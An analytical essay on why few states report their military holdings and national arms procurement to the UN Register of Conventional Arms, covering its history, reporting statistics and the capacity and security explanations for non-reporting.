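# Why states rarely report arms holdings and national procurement to the UN, and what this implies for declaring AI compute

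## What the UN Register asks states to report

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a voluntary system through which governments publish figures on their major weapons. Each year the UN asks every member state how many tanks, warships, combat aircraft and similar items it imported and exported in the previous calendar year. States may also report the weapons their armed forces hold and those they acquired from domestic producers, but far fewer do so than report imports and exports. The UN General Assembly created the Register by resolution 46/36 L of 9 December 1991, titled "Transparency in armaments", and governments submitted their first reports in 1993. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) now runs it.

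### Iraq and the 1991 resolution

The Register was a response to the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 with an arsenal acquired largely from Western and Soviet suppliers. *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Wezeman, 2003) points out that these sales were legal at the time. Governments wanted to prevent a repetition. The five permanent members of the Security Council opened talks on restraining arms sales in July 1991, but they had trouble agreeing on how to identify a destabilising sale before delivery. *Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf, 1993), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study of the Register's first year, describes openness about the trade as the first, minimal step that still looked possible.

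The European Community and Japan proposed a register of transfers only. Some developing states strongly opposed this as unfair, and the Register has faced the same objection ever since. The UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1991), a set of amendments dated 14 November, proposed instead that the Register "include production and stockpiles" from the beginning, on the same footing as transfers. The final resolution was a compromise that mentions holdings and national production, but on weaker terms than imports and exports. The Assembly passed it by 150 votes to none, with Cuba and Iraq abstaining.

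### Three kinds of data

The Register covers seven categories of weapon: battle tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The two aircraft categories now include armed drones, and states can also report transfers of small arms. Ambassador Hendrik Wagenmakers, who chaired the panel that worked out the Register's procedures in 1992, explained in an article reprinted by Laurance and colleagues that the Register covers these weapons because an army needs them for surprise attack and large-scale offensives, and because they are fairly easy to identify and count. Each category has a physical definition. A battle tank, for instance, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres.

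A transfer is an import or export of such weapons between states. According to the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs' *United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2001), an information booklet for governments, a transfer involves the passing of title and control over the equipment as well as its physical movement. A transfer can also take place without the equipment crossing a border. For example, if a state sells the tanks of a battalion stationed abroad to the host country, both governments should report a transfer. If the state instead sends twenty more of its own tanks to that battalion, neither government should report one, because the tanks have not changed owner.

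The transfer forms are the most detailed of the three. For each category, a government enters the other state in the deal, the number of items, the country of origin if it differs from the exporter, and any intermediate location. The government may also name the model in a remarks column. Without the model, the numbers can be coarse. For example, a state that exports six missile launchers and 500 missiles may write only 506. A state with no transfers should send a nil report, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it had no transfers or did not report.

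Military holdings are the weapons a state's armed forces possess at a given date. National procurement (in full, "procurement through national production") means the weapons those forces acquire in a year from producers at home. "Background information" is the resolution's term for these two categories together with statements of policy. At first there was no form for reporting holdings or national procurement. According to the booklet, the word "available" before "background information" meant that governments could send documents they already had instead of preparing new ones. They could also ask the UN not to publish their figures on holdings and national procurement.

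UNODA now has standard forms for reporting holdings and national procurement, though states may use another format. The *Standardized form for reporting information on procurement through national production* (2026) has a row for each of the seven categories, a column for the number of items and space for remarks. The form for holdings, which appears in Spanish as *Formulario normalizado para la presentación de informes sobre las existencias de material* (2026), has the same layout. Neither has a column for a partner state, because neither covers transfers between states. A government that completes both forms without adding remarks discloses only the number of items in each category, not their locations, military units or state of readiness.

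Even a total requires decisions about what to count, which the 1992 panel listed and left for later reviews. It asked whether a coastguard, a paramilitary police force or the reserves belong to the armed forces, and whether a state should include mothballed tanks or aircraft awaiting decommissioning. It also asked whether national procurement covers weapons ordered or only those delivered, and whether it includes licensed production, in which a domestic factory makes or assembles a foreign design with the designer's permission. The present forms settle two of the panel's questions. They use the same seven categories as the transfer forms, and they count items, whereas the panel had also considered monetary value.

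The transfer data can miss weapons that a state imports as complete kits and assembles at home. Under the 2001 booklet's guidance, strictly speaking neither state has to report the kit as a transfer, although either may. The importer can choose to declare the finished weapon as national procurement. The transfer forms don't cover components for assembly or co-production. So an imported weapon may appear only in the optional part of the Register, and may not appear at all if the importing state leaves that part blank.

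### Why transfers do not give the total

The three kinds of data differ in a way that matters for everything built on them. Holdings are a stock, a quantity that exists at a moment, like the water in a bath. Transfers and national procurement are flows, quantities that move during a period, like the water through the taps. Simple bookkeeping links them:

**holdings at year's end = holdings at its start + imports + national procurement − exports − losses and retirements**

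Here are two invented states that report exactly the same transfers of battle tanks.

| Battle tanks | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings on 1 January | 500 | 100 |
| Imports | +20 | +20 |
| National procurement | +60 | 0 |
| Exports | −10 | −10 |
| Losses and retirements | −40 | −30 |
| Holdings on 31 December | 530 | 80 |

Over the year, A's tank force grew by 30 and B's shrank by 20, leaving A with more than six times as many tanks as B. But the transfer returns show 20 tanks imported and 10 exported for each state, a net gain of 10, so a reader who has only those returns cannot tell the two apart.

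More complete reporting of the trade would not fix this. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade. Even if it had captured all of it every year since 1992, readers would still not know how many weapons a state had at the start, how many it had since made for itself, or how many it had lost or scrapped. The error also tends to be largest for countries with big arms industries. In 2003, Wezeman gave the example of India, which reported every year but had small reported imports because it produced most of its weapons in the Register's categories at home.

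A declaration of holdings closes most of the gap, but it cannot replace data on transfers and national procurement. Suppose State A declares 500 tanks one January and 530 the next, and its imports exceeded its exports by ten. National procurement must then have exceeded retirements by 20. State A could have procured 20 new tanks at home and retired none, or procured 60 and retired 40, and the difference matters to a neighbour. Only the figure for national procurement would show which happened. The Register has no form for losses and retirements, but a reader can calculate their total by subtraction once a state has reported its transfers, holdings and national procurement.

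The equation holds only if "exports" means weapons that leave the armed forces' own stock. If a factory sells ten new tanks directly to a foreign buyer, they count as exports but don't come from the army, so State A would end the year with 540. The Register's export form covers both new and second-hand weapons, so anyone checking the equation needs the remarks column or an outside source to know which were exported.

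### "Requested" and "invited"

In the 1991 resolution, the Assembly "calls upon" all member states to provide data on imports and exports every year, and the annex says states "are requested" to do so by a fixed date. The resolution only "invites" states to send available background information on their holdings, national procurement and policies, "pending the expansion of the Register". Under the annex, the Secretary-General was to publish the import and export data in a consolidated annual report, with only an index of the background information.

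States have no legal obligation to answer either the General Assembly's request to report arms transfers or its invitation to report holdings and national procurement. *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* (Wezeman and Wezeman) still interprets the invitation as a sign of "a lower level of commitment". That seems right, because a government that reports its transfers but omits its tank fleet has done what the Assembly asked, while one that sends no transfer report has not.

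The phrase "pending the expansion" presents the arrangement as temporary. In the same resolution, the Assembly told the 1992 panel to report on "early expansion" of the Register, including data on holdings and national procurement, and scheduled a group of governmental experts for 1994 to consider its further development. Chalmers and Greene's *Developing the UN Register* (1997) confirms that the Register started with transfers in the expectation that more would follow. Thirty-four years after that first resolution, the two levels are still there. The resolution of December 2025, quoted in UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), calls upon states "in a position to do so" to provide the extra information "voluntarily". "Calls upon" is firmer than the original verb, but the two quoted phrases qualify the request.

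### Building confidence without checking

Diplomats class the Register as a confidence-building measure, which is a step, often an exchange of information, meant to reduce mistrust and miscalculation between states. According to the expert study that the United Nations commissioned before the Register existed, states sometimes build up excessive forces out of misperception, because they lack information about what others are acquiring. A government that cannot see its neighbour's arsenal may plan for the worst, and the neighbour may respond in kind, starting an arms race that leaves both with more weapons than either wanted.

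State B in the table shows how a figure for total holdings might help. A neighbour that learns only of the 20 imported tanks may suspect an expansion and order tanks of its own. If it also learns that B's fleet fell from 100 to 80, the imports look like partial replacement of worn-out equipment. State A's full figures would be less reassuring, but they would serve the Register's other purpose, early warning. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, had this purpose in mind when he told Parliament (Hansard, *Arms transfers*) that the new register would make it easier to monitor an excessive build-up in any one country. However, a build-up is a change in holdings, and the register Hurd described covered transfers.

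The Register only provides transparency. It does not limit states' weapons, and a state may report a large purchase without justifying it. According to the summary in United Nations (2003), an expert group recalled in 2000 that the Register was not a control mechanism. The group saw participation as a way for a state to signal that it was willing to discuss its security policy with others. Wagenmakers likewise expected governments to raise any concerns with each other directly.

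No one verifies the returns or carries out inspections, and states face no penalty for filing a false report or failing to file one. Wezeman notes that governments considered a binding regime but chose a voluntary one as the fastest way to start. Ian Anthony of SIPRI, in his preface to *Arms Watch*, thought the realistic alternative was no register at all.

Transfers can be checked, though only weakly, because the exporter and importer should both report the same deal. Laurance and colleagues found that only 51 of 192 entries matched in the first year. Most of the others failed to match because one side had not taken part or had not reported the deal. Returns can disagree even when both sides report. Wezeman and Wezeman found that, for 2019, exporters listed 445 armoured combat vehicles as going to states that also submitted reports, while importers listed only 100 as coming from reporting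 exporters. They suggest that differing national definitions may be a cause, and note that states sometimes keep particular deals confidential.

Holdings and national procurement cannot even be checked against a matching entry from another government. When a state declares 530 tanks, other states must trust the number or compare it with their own intelligence and published estimates.

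## How many states report holdings and production, and whether the rest could

About 30 states a year declared their military holdings to the Register around the turn of the century, but only 15 did for 2023. Reporting of national procurement fell further, from 29 states for 2001 to five for 2023.

### The count since 1997

The table below combines four counts. Chalmers and Greene (1999), in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, reviewed the returns for 1997 but gave no separate figure for national procurement. The United Nations expert group of 2003 counted the returns for 2001, when participation was higher than in any earlier year. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, counted those for 2018, and UNODA's disarmament yearbook has the figures for 2023. The percentages are these counts divided by the UN's membership, which was 185 states in 1997,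 189 in 2001, and 193 in 2018 and 2023.

| Year covered | States reporting | With holdings | With national procurement | Holdings: % of reporters | Holdings: % of UN members | Procurement: % of reporters | Procurement: % of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 97 | 32 | – | 33 | 17 | – | – |
| 2001 | 126 | 31 | 29 | 25 | 16 | 23 | 15 |
| 2018 | 43 | 18 | 9 | 42 | 9 | 21 | 5 |
| 2023 | 69 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

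All four rows are provisional because the Register has no cutoff for late returns. Singapore, for example, sent its reports for 2020 and 2021 together in February 2023, and in August 2024 it was still finalising those for 2022 and 2023, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's Input for Reports to UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2024). A count made soon after the deadline will miss states that report later.

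The row for 2018 is the least certain, because Wezeman and colleagues used the public records as they stood on 15 August 2020 and warn that technical problems may have kept some reports out of the database. But the decline doesn't depend on that row. Even if the database had lost a third of the declarations of holdings for 2018, the true number would have been 27, still below the 31 for 2001, and the count for 2023 is lower again. UNODA's totals for 2023 also vary a little. The yearbook gives 65 reports in its overview and 69 in its passage on the Register, while UNODA's February 2026 note to governments gives 71. The same note gives 75 as the number of states that reported in 2025.

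### Two percentages that moved apart

From 2001 to 2018 the share of UN members that declared holdings fell from 16 to 9 per cent. Among states that submitted a report, the share rose from 25 to 42 per cent, because the number of reports fell by about two-thirds while the number of states declaring holdings fell by about two-fifths.

Nil reports account for much of this. Of the 126 governments that reported for 2001, 77 had no transfers to report, and some of those had no weapons in the seven categories. Chalmers and Greene noted that four of the five newcomers for 1997 (Kiribati, Micronesia, Niue and San Marino) had no substantial armed forces. A report from such a state raises the number of reporters but adds almost nothing to what others know about holdings. If all 77 had not reported for 2001, the total would have dropped to 49, and the share declaring holdings could have risen as high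 as 63 per cent without any government disclosing more. The share would have been lower than that if some of the 77 had declared holdings alongside their nil reports, as Venezuela did for 1997.

States that report only occasionally had a similar effect. The United Nations group found that 52 states had reported in every one of the Register's first ten years, while 20 had reported only once. Chalmers and Greene counted 13 states that returned in 1998 after an absence and 11 that dropped out. The total for 2018 was 43, fewer than the 52 states that had once reported every year. Unless the database was missing many reports, the Register had lost some of its regular participants as well as occasional ones.

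The number of reporting states fell most outside Europe. Between the reports for 2001 and 2023, it fell from 26 to 13 in Latin America and the Caribbean, from 17 to 8 in Africa, and from about 30 to 7 in Asia and the Pacific. Eleven Pacific island states reported for 2001, more than reported from all of Asia and the Pacific for 2023. In the group of Western European and other states, the number fell only from 29 to 26.

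The pattern reversed after 2018, when the number of reports rose from 43 to 69 but three fewer states declared holdings and four fewer declared national procurement. There were only eight nil reports for 2023, too few to explain this. A more likely cause is the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, which requires its parties to report their arms imports and exports every year. A party can now tick a box on its treaty report to have UNODA use it as a submission to the Register, and UNODA attributes part of the recent increase in reports to this arrangement. But the treaty report covers only transfers, so a government that does no more than tick the box takes part in the Register without declaring its holdings or national procurement.

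The share of UN members that report is the better measure of how much states know about each other's arsenals, and it has fallen in every row of the table. But it weights Germany and Kiribati equally, and it doesn't reflect how much a declaration of holdings contains, which can be a great deal or almost nothing.

### What the reporting states disclose

A return counts as a declaration of holdings even if it gives only seven totals, one for each category of weapon. Of the 18 states that declared holdings for 2018, 12 also described the weapons, among them Argentina, Canada, Lithuania, Sweden and the United Kingdom. That is a higher proportion than for 1997, when Chalmers and Greene found that almost half of 32 states named types, though slightly fewer states. Most of the states that stopped declaring holdings seem to have been ones that gave only totals.

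Wezeman and colleagues examined 14 countries that were involved in military confrontations or lay in tense regions. Of these, only Germany and Japan had sent the Register all three kinds of data every year and also given the UN, under a separate scheme, a detailed yearly breakdown of their military spending. Germany describes all the weapon types in its reports on transfers and procurement. Japan is nearly as open but leaves out missiles, for "reasons of national security". States often leave out missiles. When Britain and Germany first named the types of weapon they held, in their returns for 1997, both did so for every category except missiles.

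France usually reports its transfers, holdings and procurement, but it has missed some years and the level of detail varies. It named the weapons it had transferred in its report for 2016 but not in its report for 2017. It has generally described the land systems and aircraft in its figures for holdings and procurement, but not the ships or missiles. It sent the Register nothing for 2018, although it reported that year's transfers under the Arms Trade Treaty and to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states.

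The United States has reported on holdings and national procurement from the beginning. It usually describes the weapons it exports but gives only totals for its own forces. For 2017 it reported that it had procured eight warships from its own shipyards. Wezeman and colleagues identified them from American government sources. One was a lightly armed 260-tonne vessel for patrolling coastal waters, and another was a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier. The entry would have been the same if all eight had been patrol boats, so other governments could learn almost nothing from it about American naval power.

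A reported total can also be wrong. When Australia first declared its holdings, in its return for 1997, it left out its four submarines. Chalmers and Greene thought the submarines clearly fell within the Register's definition of a warship, and could not find a reason for the omission. Outsiders noticed it because Australia's submarine fleet was public knowledge. They would be less likely to notice a similar omission by a more secretive state.

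Several of the largest military powers report neither their holdings nor their national procurement. As of October 2020, Russia had reported its transfers for every year since 1992, but never the other two. India had never reported them either, though it had declared imports of complete weapons for most years. China reported only transfers. Pakistan had reported transfers almost every year until 2015, and nothing else. India, China and Pakistan might be expected to gain from knowing each other's real numbers, since India has fought wars with both of the others and still has border disputes with them.

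### Too few staff and too many forms

One explanation for these gaps is that governments can't manage the work. The 2003 United Nations expert group attributed missing and irregular reports partly to weak institutions, bureaucratic obstacles, and a lack of resources and awareness of how the Register works. It also listed political reasons and armed conflict. More recent reviews add "reporting fatigue", meaning officials face too many requests for similar information. The same small office may have to prepare an Arms Trade Treaty report, a return on military spending for another UN scheme, a report on small arms and a report for a regional organisation. Reporting holdings probably takes more coordination than reporting transfers, since the diplomats who file the report will often have to get the figures from the armed forces.

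There is good evidence that this matters for reporting in general. The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its parties to report, yet on average just under 30 per cent of them failed to do so for the years 2015 to 2018. Officials from West and Southern Africa who attended UN workshops in 2002 named bureaucratic difficulties as one reason for not taking part in the Register, alongside regional tensions and worries about national security. Many of the absent African states would probably have needed to submit only a nil return.

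More governments also reported when reporting became easier. After the expert group of 2000 recommended a simplified form for nil reports, the UN distributed one and held regional workshops. The number of Pacific island states that reported rose from three for 1999 to 13 for 2000. The form and workshops may not explain the whole increase, but one would expect a rise that large among states with hardly any weapons if paperwork had been the obstacle.

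The UN secretariat was short of resources too. The 2003 group asked it to restore the money and staff "originally devoted to setting up and operating the Register". A lack of funds had already prevented a study of whether states could file electronically. Governments now have an online reporting tool in the six official UN languages, and UNODA offers annual training and a step-by-step guide in three of those languages. More than 50 officials attended the workshops in May 2024. A state that expects no transfers can file a nil report that stays valid for three years.

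These improvements did not bring in more declarations of holdings, which suggests that lack of capacity is not the main reason states withhold them. Participation rose from 97 states for 1997 to 126 for 2001, while the number declaring holdings went from 32 to 31. Between 2018 and 2023 participation rose again, from 43 to 69, while the number declaring holdings fell from 18 to 15. This is a rough test, because most of the help concerned transfers. The simplified form is for states with no transfers, and the tick-box passes on transfer data. Nobody has yet offered governments an equally easy way to declare holdings. Still, a government that already fills in the transfer forms has a contact person and a login, and at a minimum it would only have to add seven totals for holdings and seven for national procurement.

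Lack of awareness is even less convincing as a general explanation. By UNODA's count, 175 member states have reported to the Register at least once and 75 did so in 2025, so about 100 governments that had reported before did not report that year. Some of them may have nobody left who knows the procedure, because officials move on. But UNODA writes to every permanent mission each year to ask for the data.

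### What governments publish at home

A more direct test of whether a government could report is what it already publishes for its own parliament and public. The table shows what Wezeman and colleagues found in 2020.

| Country | Transfers, to the Register | Holdings and national procurement, to the Register | Information on procurement at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Every year | Totals only | Exact numbers of major arms in budget requests |
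| France | Most years | Most years, in varying detail | Most of what its UN reports leave out |
| Russia | Every year | Never | Usually a yearly overview of deliveries by category |
| India | Most years | Never | Fairly detailed, but scattered over several documents |
| Pakistan | Almost every year until 2015 | Never | Production of selected major arms |
| China | Yes | No | No regular, comprehensive documents |
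| Iran | None since its report for 1998 | None since 1998 | Nothing detailed |
| Nigeria | Never | Never | Planned purchases in the annual budget |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Never | Never | No overview |

The American case is the clearest. The US Navy lists its ships and their commissioning dates on its website, and the Defense Department publishes how many of each major weapon it has requested money for. The United States could therefore name the eight warships with little effort and without revealing any secrets. Wezeman and colleagues think it could expand its reports "with relative ease". Low priority seems the most likely reason it reports only totals, since the Assembly asks for nothing more and few people complain.

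Russia and India could also report at least part of their national procurement from material they have already released. An Indian official would have to compile the figures, because the government publishes no standard yearly list by number and type. The Register's definitions may differ from the categories in a national budget, and a weapon in a budget request may arrive years later or never. These problems are smaller for a defence ministry than for an outside researcher, because the ministry knows what it has paid for and received.

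Budgets suggest the same about a much larger group of states. Wezeman and colleagues looked for official military spending figures in 169 countries and found them for 147, of which 138 included a breakdown that could give some indication of procurement spending. Only 30 states had reported their 2018 military spending to the UN, under a scheme separate from the Register. So over a hundred governments had published spending figures but not sent them to the UN. However, a budget line labelled "capital" does not show how many tanks a state bought, so this evidence is more about willingness to fill in UN forms than about the Register's own data.

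The documents states publish at home are weaker evidence that they could report their holdings, because most cover what a state buys, not what it owns. But an army needs to know how many tanks it has to crew them, maintain them and order spare parts. Many governments also compile such figures for other governments. The OSCE's rules require its participating states, including Russia, to exchange information every year on part of their holdings, in reports that are not public.

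Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 2024 they filed a record 113, against about 70 for the Register. Preparing a report may require consulting the health, agriculture and defence ministries, which looks like at least as much work as getting seven totals from the armed forces, although a party with nothing to declare can say so on a single form. At least 40 governments that did not report to the Register therefore probably have someone who can complete an annual security questionnaire.

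### Which non-reporters the explanation fits

Inability plausibly explains why small states with few or no weapons don't report. A foreign ministry with a handful of staff has obligations that matter more to the country than filing a nil report to the Register, and neighbours lose little if it doesn't file one. This probably explains much of the fall in reporting among Pacific and Caribbean states. These states account for a large part of the drop in participation but hold hardly any of the world's undeclared tanks.

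Some countries at war or recovering from one may also be unable to report, because the government may not know what its forces still have. But Tajikistan, one of the poorest former Soviet republics, declared its military holdings for the first time in 1998, a year after its civil war ended. If Tajikistan could produce the figures then, most states with a functioning defence ministry could do so now.

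Chalmers and Greene found that states in sub-Saharan Africa with arms transfers to disclose tended not to report. Nine states in the region reported for 1997, and all but South Africa and Cameroon sent nil reports. Cameroon declared six combat aircraft bought from South Africa. Exporters listed deliveries to Botswana, Eritrea, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and several other states that sent no report. A shortage of staff may explain some of this, since a nil report is easier to write than a list of imports, but it cannot explain all of it. In Latin America, by contrast, the states most involved in the arms trade were more likely to report.

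Nigeria, a more recent example, has never reported to the Register, but it prepared an Arms Trade Treaty report on its transfers for 2018 and chose to share it only with the treaty's parties. Its officials had compiled the data, so the government's objection, at least that year, was to publishing it.

Some states that leave the national procurement form blank have little or nothing to report on it. Of the 23 states that reported only transfers for 2018, most had no industry able to make many, or any, of the weapons in the Register's categories. Wezeman and colleagues note that import data should cover nearly all the procurement of such states, provided the data are accurate. A nil report on national procurement would still be useful, as it is for transfers, but little information is lost without one. The number of states that could report substantial national procurement is therefore far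 below 193, and the five that did so for 2023 are a larger fraction of that group than they appear to be in the table. This reasoning doesn't apply to holdings, because a state that imports all its weapons still has holdings to report.

Fatigue and low priority best explain why some capable states report late or irregularly. Singapore's two-year batches fit this explanation, as does France's missing report for 2018, since France had already compiled its transfer data for two other bodies. Busy officials may also do what the Assembly requests and skip what it only invites, which could explain why some states with open defence budgets and good relations with their neighbours report only transfers. Chalmers and Greene listed Finland, Norway and South Korea among the few OECD members that did not regularly declare holdings in the late 1990s, and all three had competent officials. South Korea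 may well have had other reasons, given its confrontation with North Korea.

The explanation fails for the large military powers that report transfers but not holdings or procurement. Russia, China, India and Pakistan all had officials in the expert group that reviewed the Register in 2003, as did Iran, so their governments knew what the optional part involved. China has also shown that its participation depends on political decisions, not staffing. After five years of regular reporting, it withheld its report in 1998 in protest at the United States' listing of arms exports to Taiwan, and it later resumed.

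Inability also doesn't plausibly explain why Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have never submitted anything to the Register, since both can afford to hire as many officials as the task requires. In the 1990s, Arab League states, led by Egypt, said they stayed out because the Register omits weapons of mass destruction. A longer training course or a better online form would not address that objection.

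## The security argument for keeping stocks secret

Russia, China, India and Pakistan have the staff to fill in the Register's form for military holdings but leave it blank. Such governments often cite national security, usually in very few words. Laurance and colleagues report that after the General Assembly's vote in 1991, Pakistan and Singapore stated for the record that the Register had to take account of states' security interests. According to Chalmers and Greene, China argued in the Register's early years that its requirements were almost too burdensome and might even threaten Chinese security. They also name China, India and Israel as states that were not ready to treat holdings and national procurement on the same footing as transfers. In 1999 they thought Russian and Pakistani attitudes were changing too slowly for agreement to be likely. Japan cites national security for leaving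 out its missiles.

In its 2003 report, adopted by consensus, the United Nations expert group recognised "the sensitivities concerning military holdings" and noted that security concerns, among others, could affect whether a state reports.

None of these statements describes the harm that a published total would do. Spelled out, the argument behind them needs three premises:

1. A total for each category of weapon reveals something an enemy could use, such as a state's strengths, its gaps or how long it could keep fighting.
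2. Rivals do not already know it.
3. The harm from revealing it is greater than the reassurance it brings.

If any of the three is false, a state has no security reason to withhold the figure.

### What a total gives away

In 1932, when governments were discussing whether inspectors should check each other's armaments, the British Admiralty advised the cabinet against it in an internal memorandum. It warned that inspectors might discover that some of Britain's stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". The Admiralty thought this shortage was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes the memorandum from the British archives. A year later, ministers also worried about what an ally would learn. Britain had promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against a German attack, and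 inspection would have shown the French how poorly equipped Britain was to do so.

The Admiralty was worried about stores, whereas the Register asks mainly about vehicles, ships and aircraft. A total of 500 tanks gives a rough idea of an army's size, but it doesn't reveal the locations and readiness that an enemy would need to know to plan an attack.

The Australian government tried to separate safe from unsafe information at a workshop on the Register in Tokyo in January 1993. According to a summary by Laurance and colleagues, it thought most defence ministries would refuse to share their contingency plans, intelligence capabilities, weapon characteristics, readiness, deployments, details of bases, and war stocks of sensitive items such as missiles. But it expected security to improve if states were open about defence budgets, exercises, new acquisitions, major arms transfers and the order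 of battle, which is the list of a force's units and their equipment. Of the Register's seven categories, only missiles clearly belong on the first list.

Missiles differ from other weapons such as tanks, which may fight for weeks, because each can be fired only once. A coastal state that declares 60 anti-ship missiles tells an enemy fleet how many it may have to survive before the state runs out. That would explain why Japan, Britain and Germany are all more guarded about missiles than about their other weapons. The Register already gives states some protection by combining missiles and launchers in a single figure. Herbert Wulf, who co-wrote *Arms Watch*, recalled that Britain and the United States refused to separate the two when the 1992 panel worked out the procedures.

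A series of totals, read with a state's other returns, also reveals its losses and retirements. In peacetime, this mostly shows how fast an army is scrapping old equipment. A government at war would be publishing its tank and aircraft losses, which enemy commanders badly want to know. Totals reveal more about small forces. If a navy with four submarines declares three the following year, its neighbours learn that it has lost a quarter of its submarines.

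So the claim that totals are revealing is convincing for missiles, states at war and some small forces. It is much weaker for the tanks and aircraft of a large power at peace, and those are the figures Russia, China and India withhold.

### What rivals already know

In its memorandum, the Admiralty treated ships differently from stores. It saw no need for inspectors to count warships, because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". A battleship took years to build, in a dockyard that foreign spies and journalists could watch. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars without inspections, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A photograph of an airfield might show how many aircraft an enemy had in service, but it showed little about reserves or how quickly a factory could switch from airliners to bombers.

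Satellites later let states count many more of each other's weapons from outside. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of strategic weapons in 1964 but agreed to limit them in the SALT I talks, which ended in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellite surveillance, which made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos. Satellites were less useful for counting smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night.

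Much of this information is now public. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research organisation in London, publishes *The Military Balance* every year, with estimates of the equipment held by the armed forces of more than 170 countries. Private researchers can buy satellite images and count the aircraft on a runway or the tanks in an open-air depot. Even when a government refuses to tell the UN how many tanks it has, a published estimate usually exists.

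Laurance and colleagues note that before 1990 the major powers and Iraq's neighbours knew a good deal about its arsenal and did little to stop the deliveries. This weakens the case for secrecy, since Iraq could not hide its stocks. It also weakens the case for the Register, because the governments that might have acted already had much of the information. Laurance and colleagues add, however, that a lack of detail about particular weapons may have led to misperceptions.

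Someone planning an attack has to allow for errors in any estimate of a state's stocks, and an official figure, if true, removes some of that doubt. A state with its own satellites and spies can know far more about its neighbours than they know about it, so secrecy gives the least protection against the best-equipped adversaries and works better against poorer neighbours and the country's own public. Even against poorer neighbours, it mostly protects things that are small, mobile or kept indoors, because ships and large aircraft are hard to hide from anyone who can buy satellite images.

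### Whether openness favours the strong

If a total does reveal something new, whether that does harm may depend on how strong the state is. In a 1993 paper, which Laurance and colleagues reprint in part, Chalmers and Greene observe that weak states rely more than strong ones on deceit and uncertainty to make up for what they lack. Their example is the Soviet Union in the 1950s. If it had exchanged the kind of data that the START treaties later required, the United States might have become more confident that it could destroy Soviet nuclear forces in a first strike. Openness can make a surprise attack harder to prepare, but Chalmers and Greene warn that a badly designed scheme could also make one more likely to succeed.

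The same reporting rule can therefore disadvantage one state much more than another. Western democracies already publish a lot about their forces, so a declaration to the UN reveals little more. Chalmers and Greene think these states can be "relatively relaxed" about the military disadvantages of reporting. A poor or secretive state gives up more secrecy by reporting, and it may have fewer real forces to rely on once its rivals know its true strength.

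Uncertainty about a state's weapons may lead a rival to build more of its own, whereas this argument assumes that it makes the rival cautious. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it was far behind, but by then the "missile gap" had helped to justify a large American missile programme. Soviet secrecy may well have discouraged an attack in 1958, but it also left the Soviet Union facing a better-armed opponent a few years later.

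Planners who have to guess an enemy's strength have reason to guess high, because overestimating it wastes money, whereas underestimating it may lose a war. The Register is meant to prevent this kind of misperception, and UNODA sums up the case for reporting as "transparency builds trust".

Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on who sees the figure. A low figure will reassure a neighbour that mainly fears attack, but it may tempt one that is looking for an opportunity. An ally may start to doubt whether the state can keep its promises, as Britain feared the French would. The UN publishes returns to the Register, so all of these states can see them. Some governments that leave the Register's form blank do give such figures to selected governments in private, which suggests that they worry more about who sees the figures than about the figures themselves.

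There is little sign that declaring holdings has hurt the states that do it. Chalmers and Greene, reviewing the returns for 1997, mention none that suffered for it. But this is limited evidence, because the states that volunteer are likely to be the ones with the least to fear. Most were members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, and many of those had American protection. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to Pakistan if it declared its holdings.

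### Why a transfer is easier to admit

A government that reports an import reveals something the seller already knows and may publish anyway. Saudi Arabia has never reported to the Register, but this gained it very little secrecy, because Laurance and colleagues could reconstruct its imports for 1992 from the returns of five suppliers. It received 483 armoured combat vehicles from Canada, Britain and the United States, 175 artillery pieces from France and 11 combat aircraft. It also received 50,382 missiles, rockets and launchers, nearly all of them Brazilian rockets. Laurance and colleagues knew of no other supplier in these categories that year and judged the result realistic.

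Trading partners also fill in smaller gaps. Britain reported importing 6,888 missiles and launchers from Germany without naming the type, and Germany identified them in its own return as rockets for a multiple launcher. When China withheld its report for 1997, Pakistan still reported eight missiles and launchers from China. Iran reported for each of the first five years, but it seems to have admitted only what others had made public, since Chalmers and Greene found that its returns always exactly matched what its suppliers had already submitted.

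Because a transfer involves two states, their returns can also be compared, but they often don't match. In the first year, cross-checking confirmed 90 per cent of the tanks that states reported but only 13 per cent of the missiles and launchers. Four years later, by Chalmers and Greene's count, exporters listed 152 transfers, of which 96 went to states that also took part. Importers confirmed 40 transfers, which is 26 per cent of the total and 42 per cent of those to participating states. The following year, the rate for participating states was still "stuck at about 40%". The United States did worse than other large exporters, with 18 per cent of its reported exports matching in the first of these two years and 24 per cent in the second.

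Most of the mismatches were probably innocent. Chalmers and Greene blame clerical mistakes, different readings of the seven categories, and disagreement about when a transfer takes place. South Africa at first reported selling two Impala combat aircraft to Cameroon, while Cameroon reported buying six. South Africa then checked its records and sent the UN a correction. Other differences stayed unexplained. Hungary reported importing 100 tanks from Belarus, which reported no exports to Hungary. Chalmers and Greene regard some disagreement as healthy, because consistently perfect matches may mean that two governments have settled their figures in advance. By that standard, Iran's perfect record does little to show that its reports were accurate.

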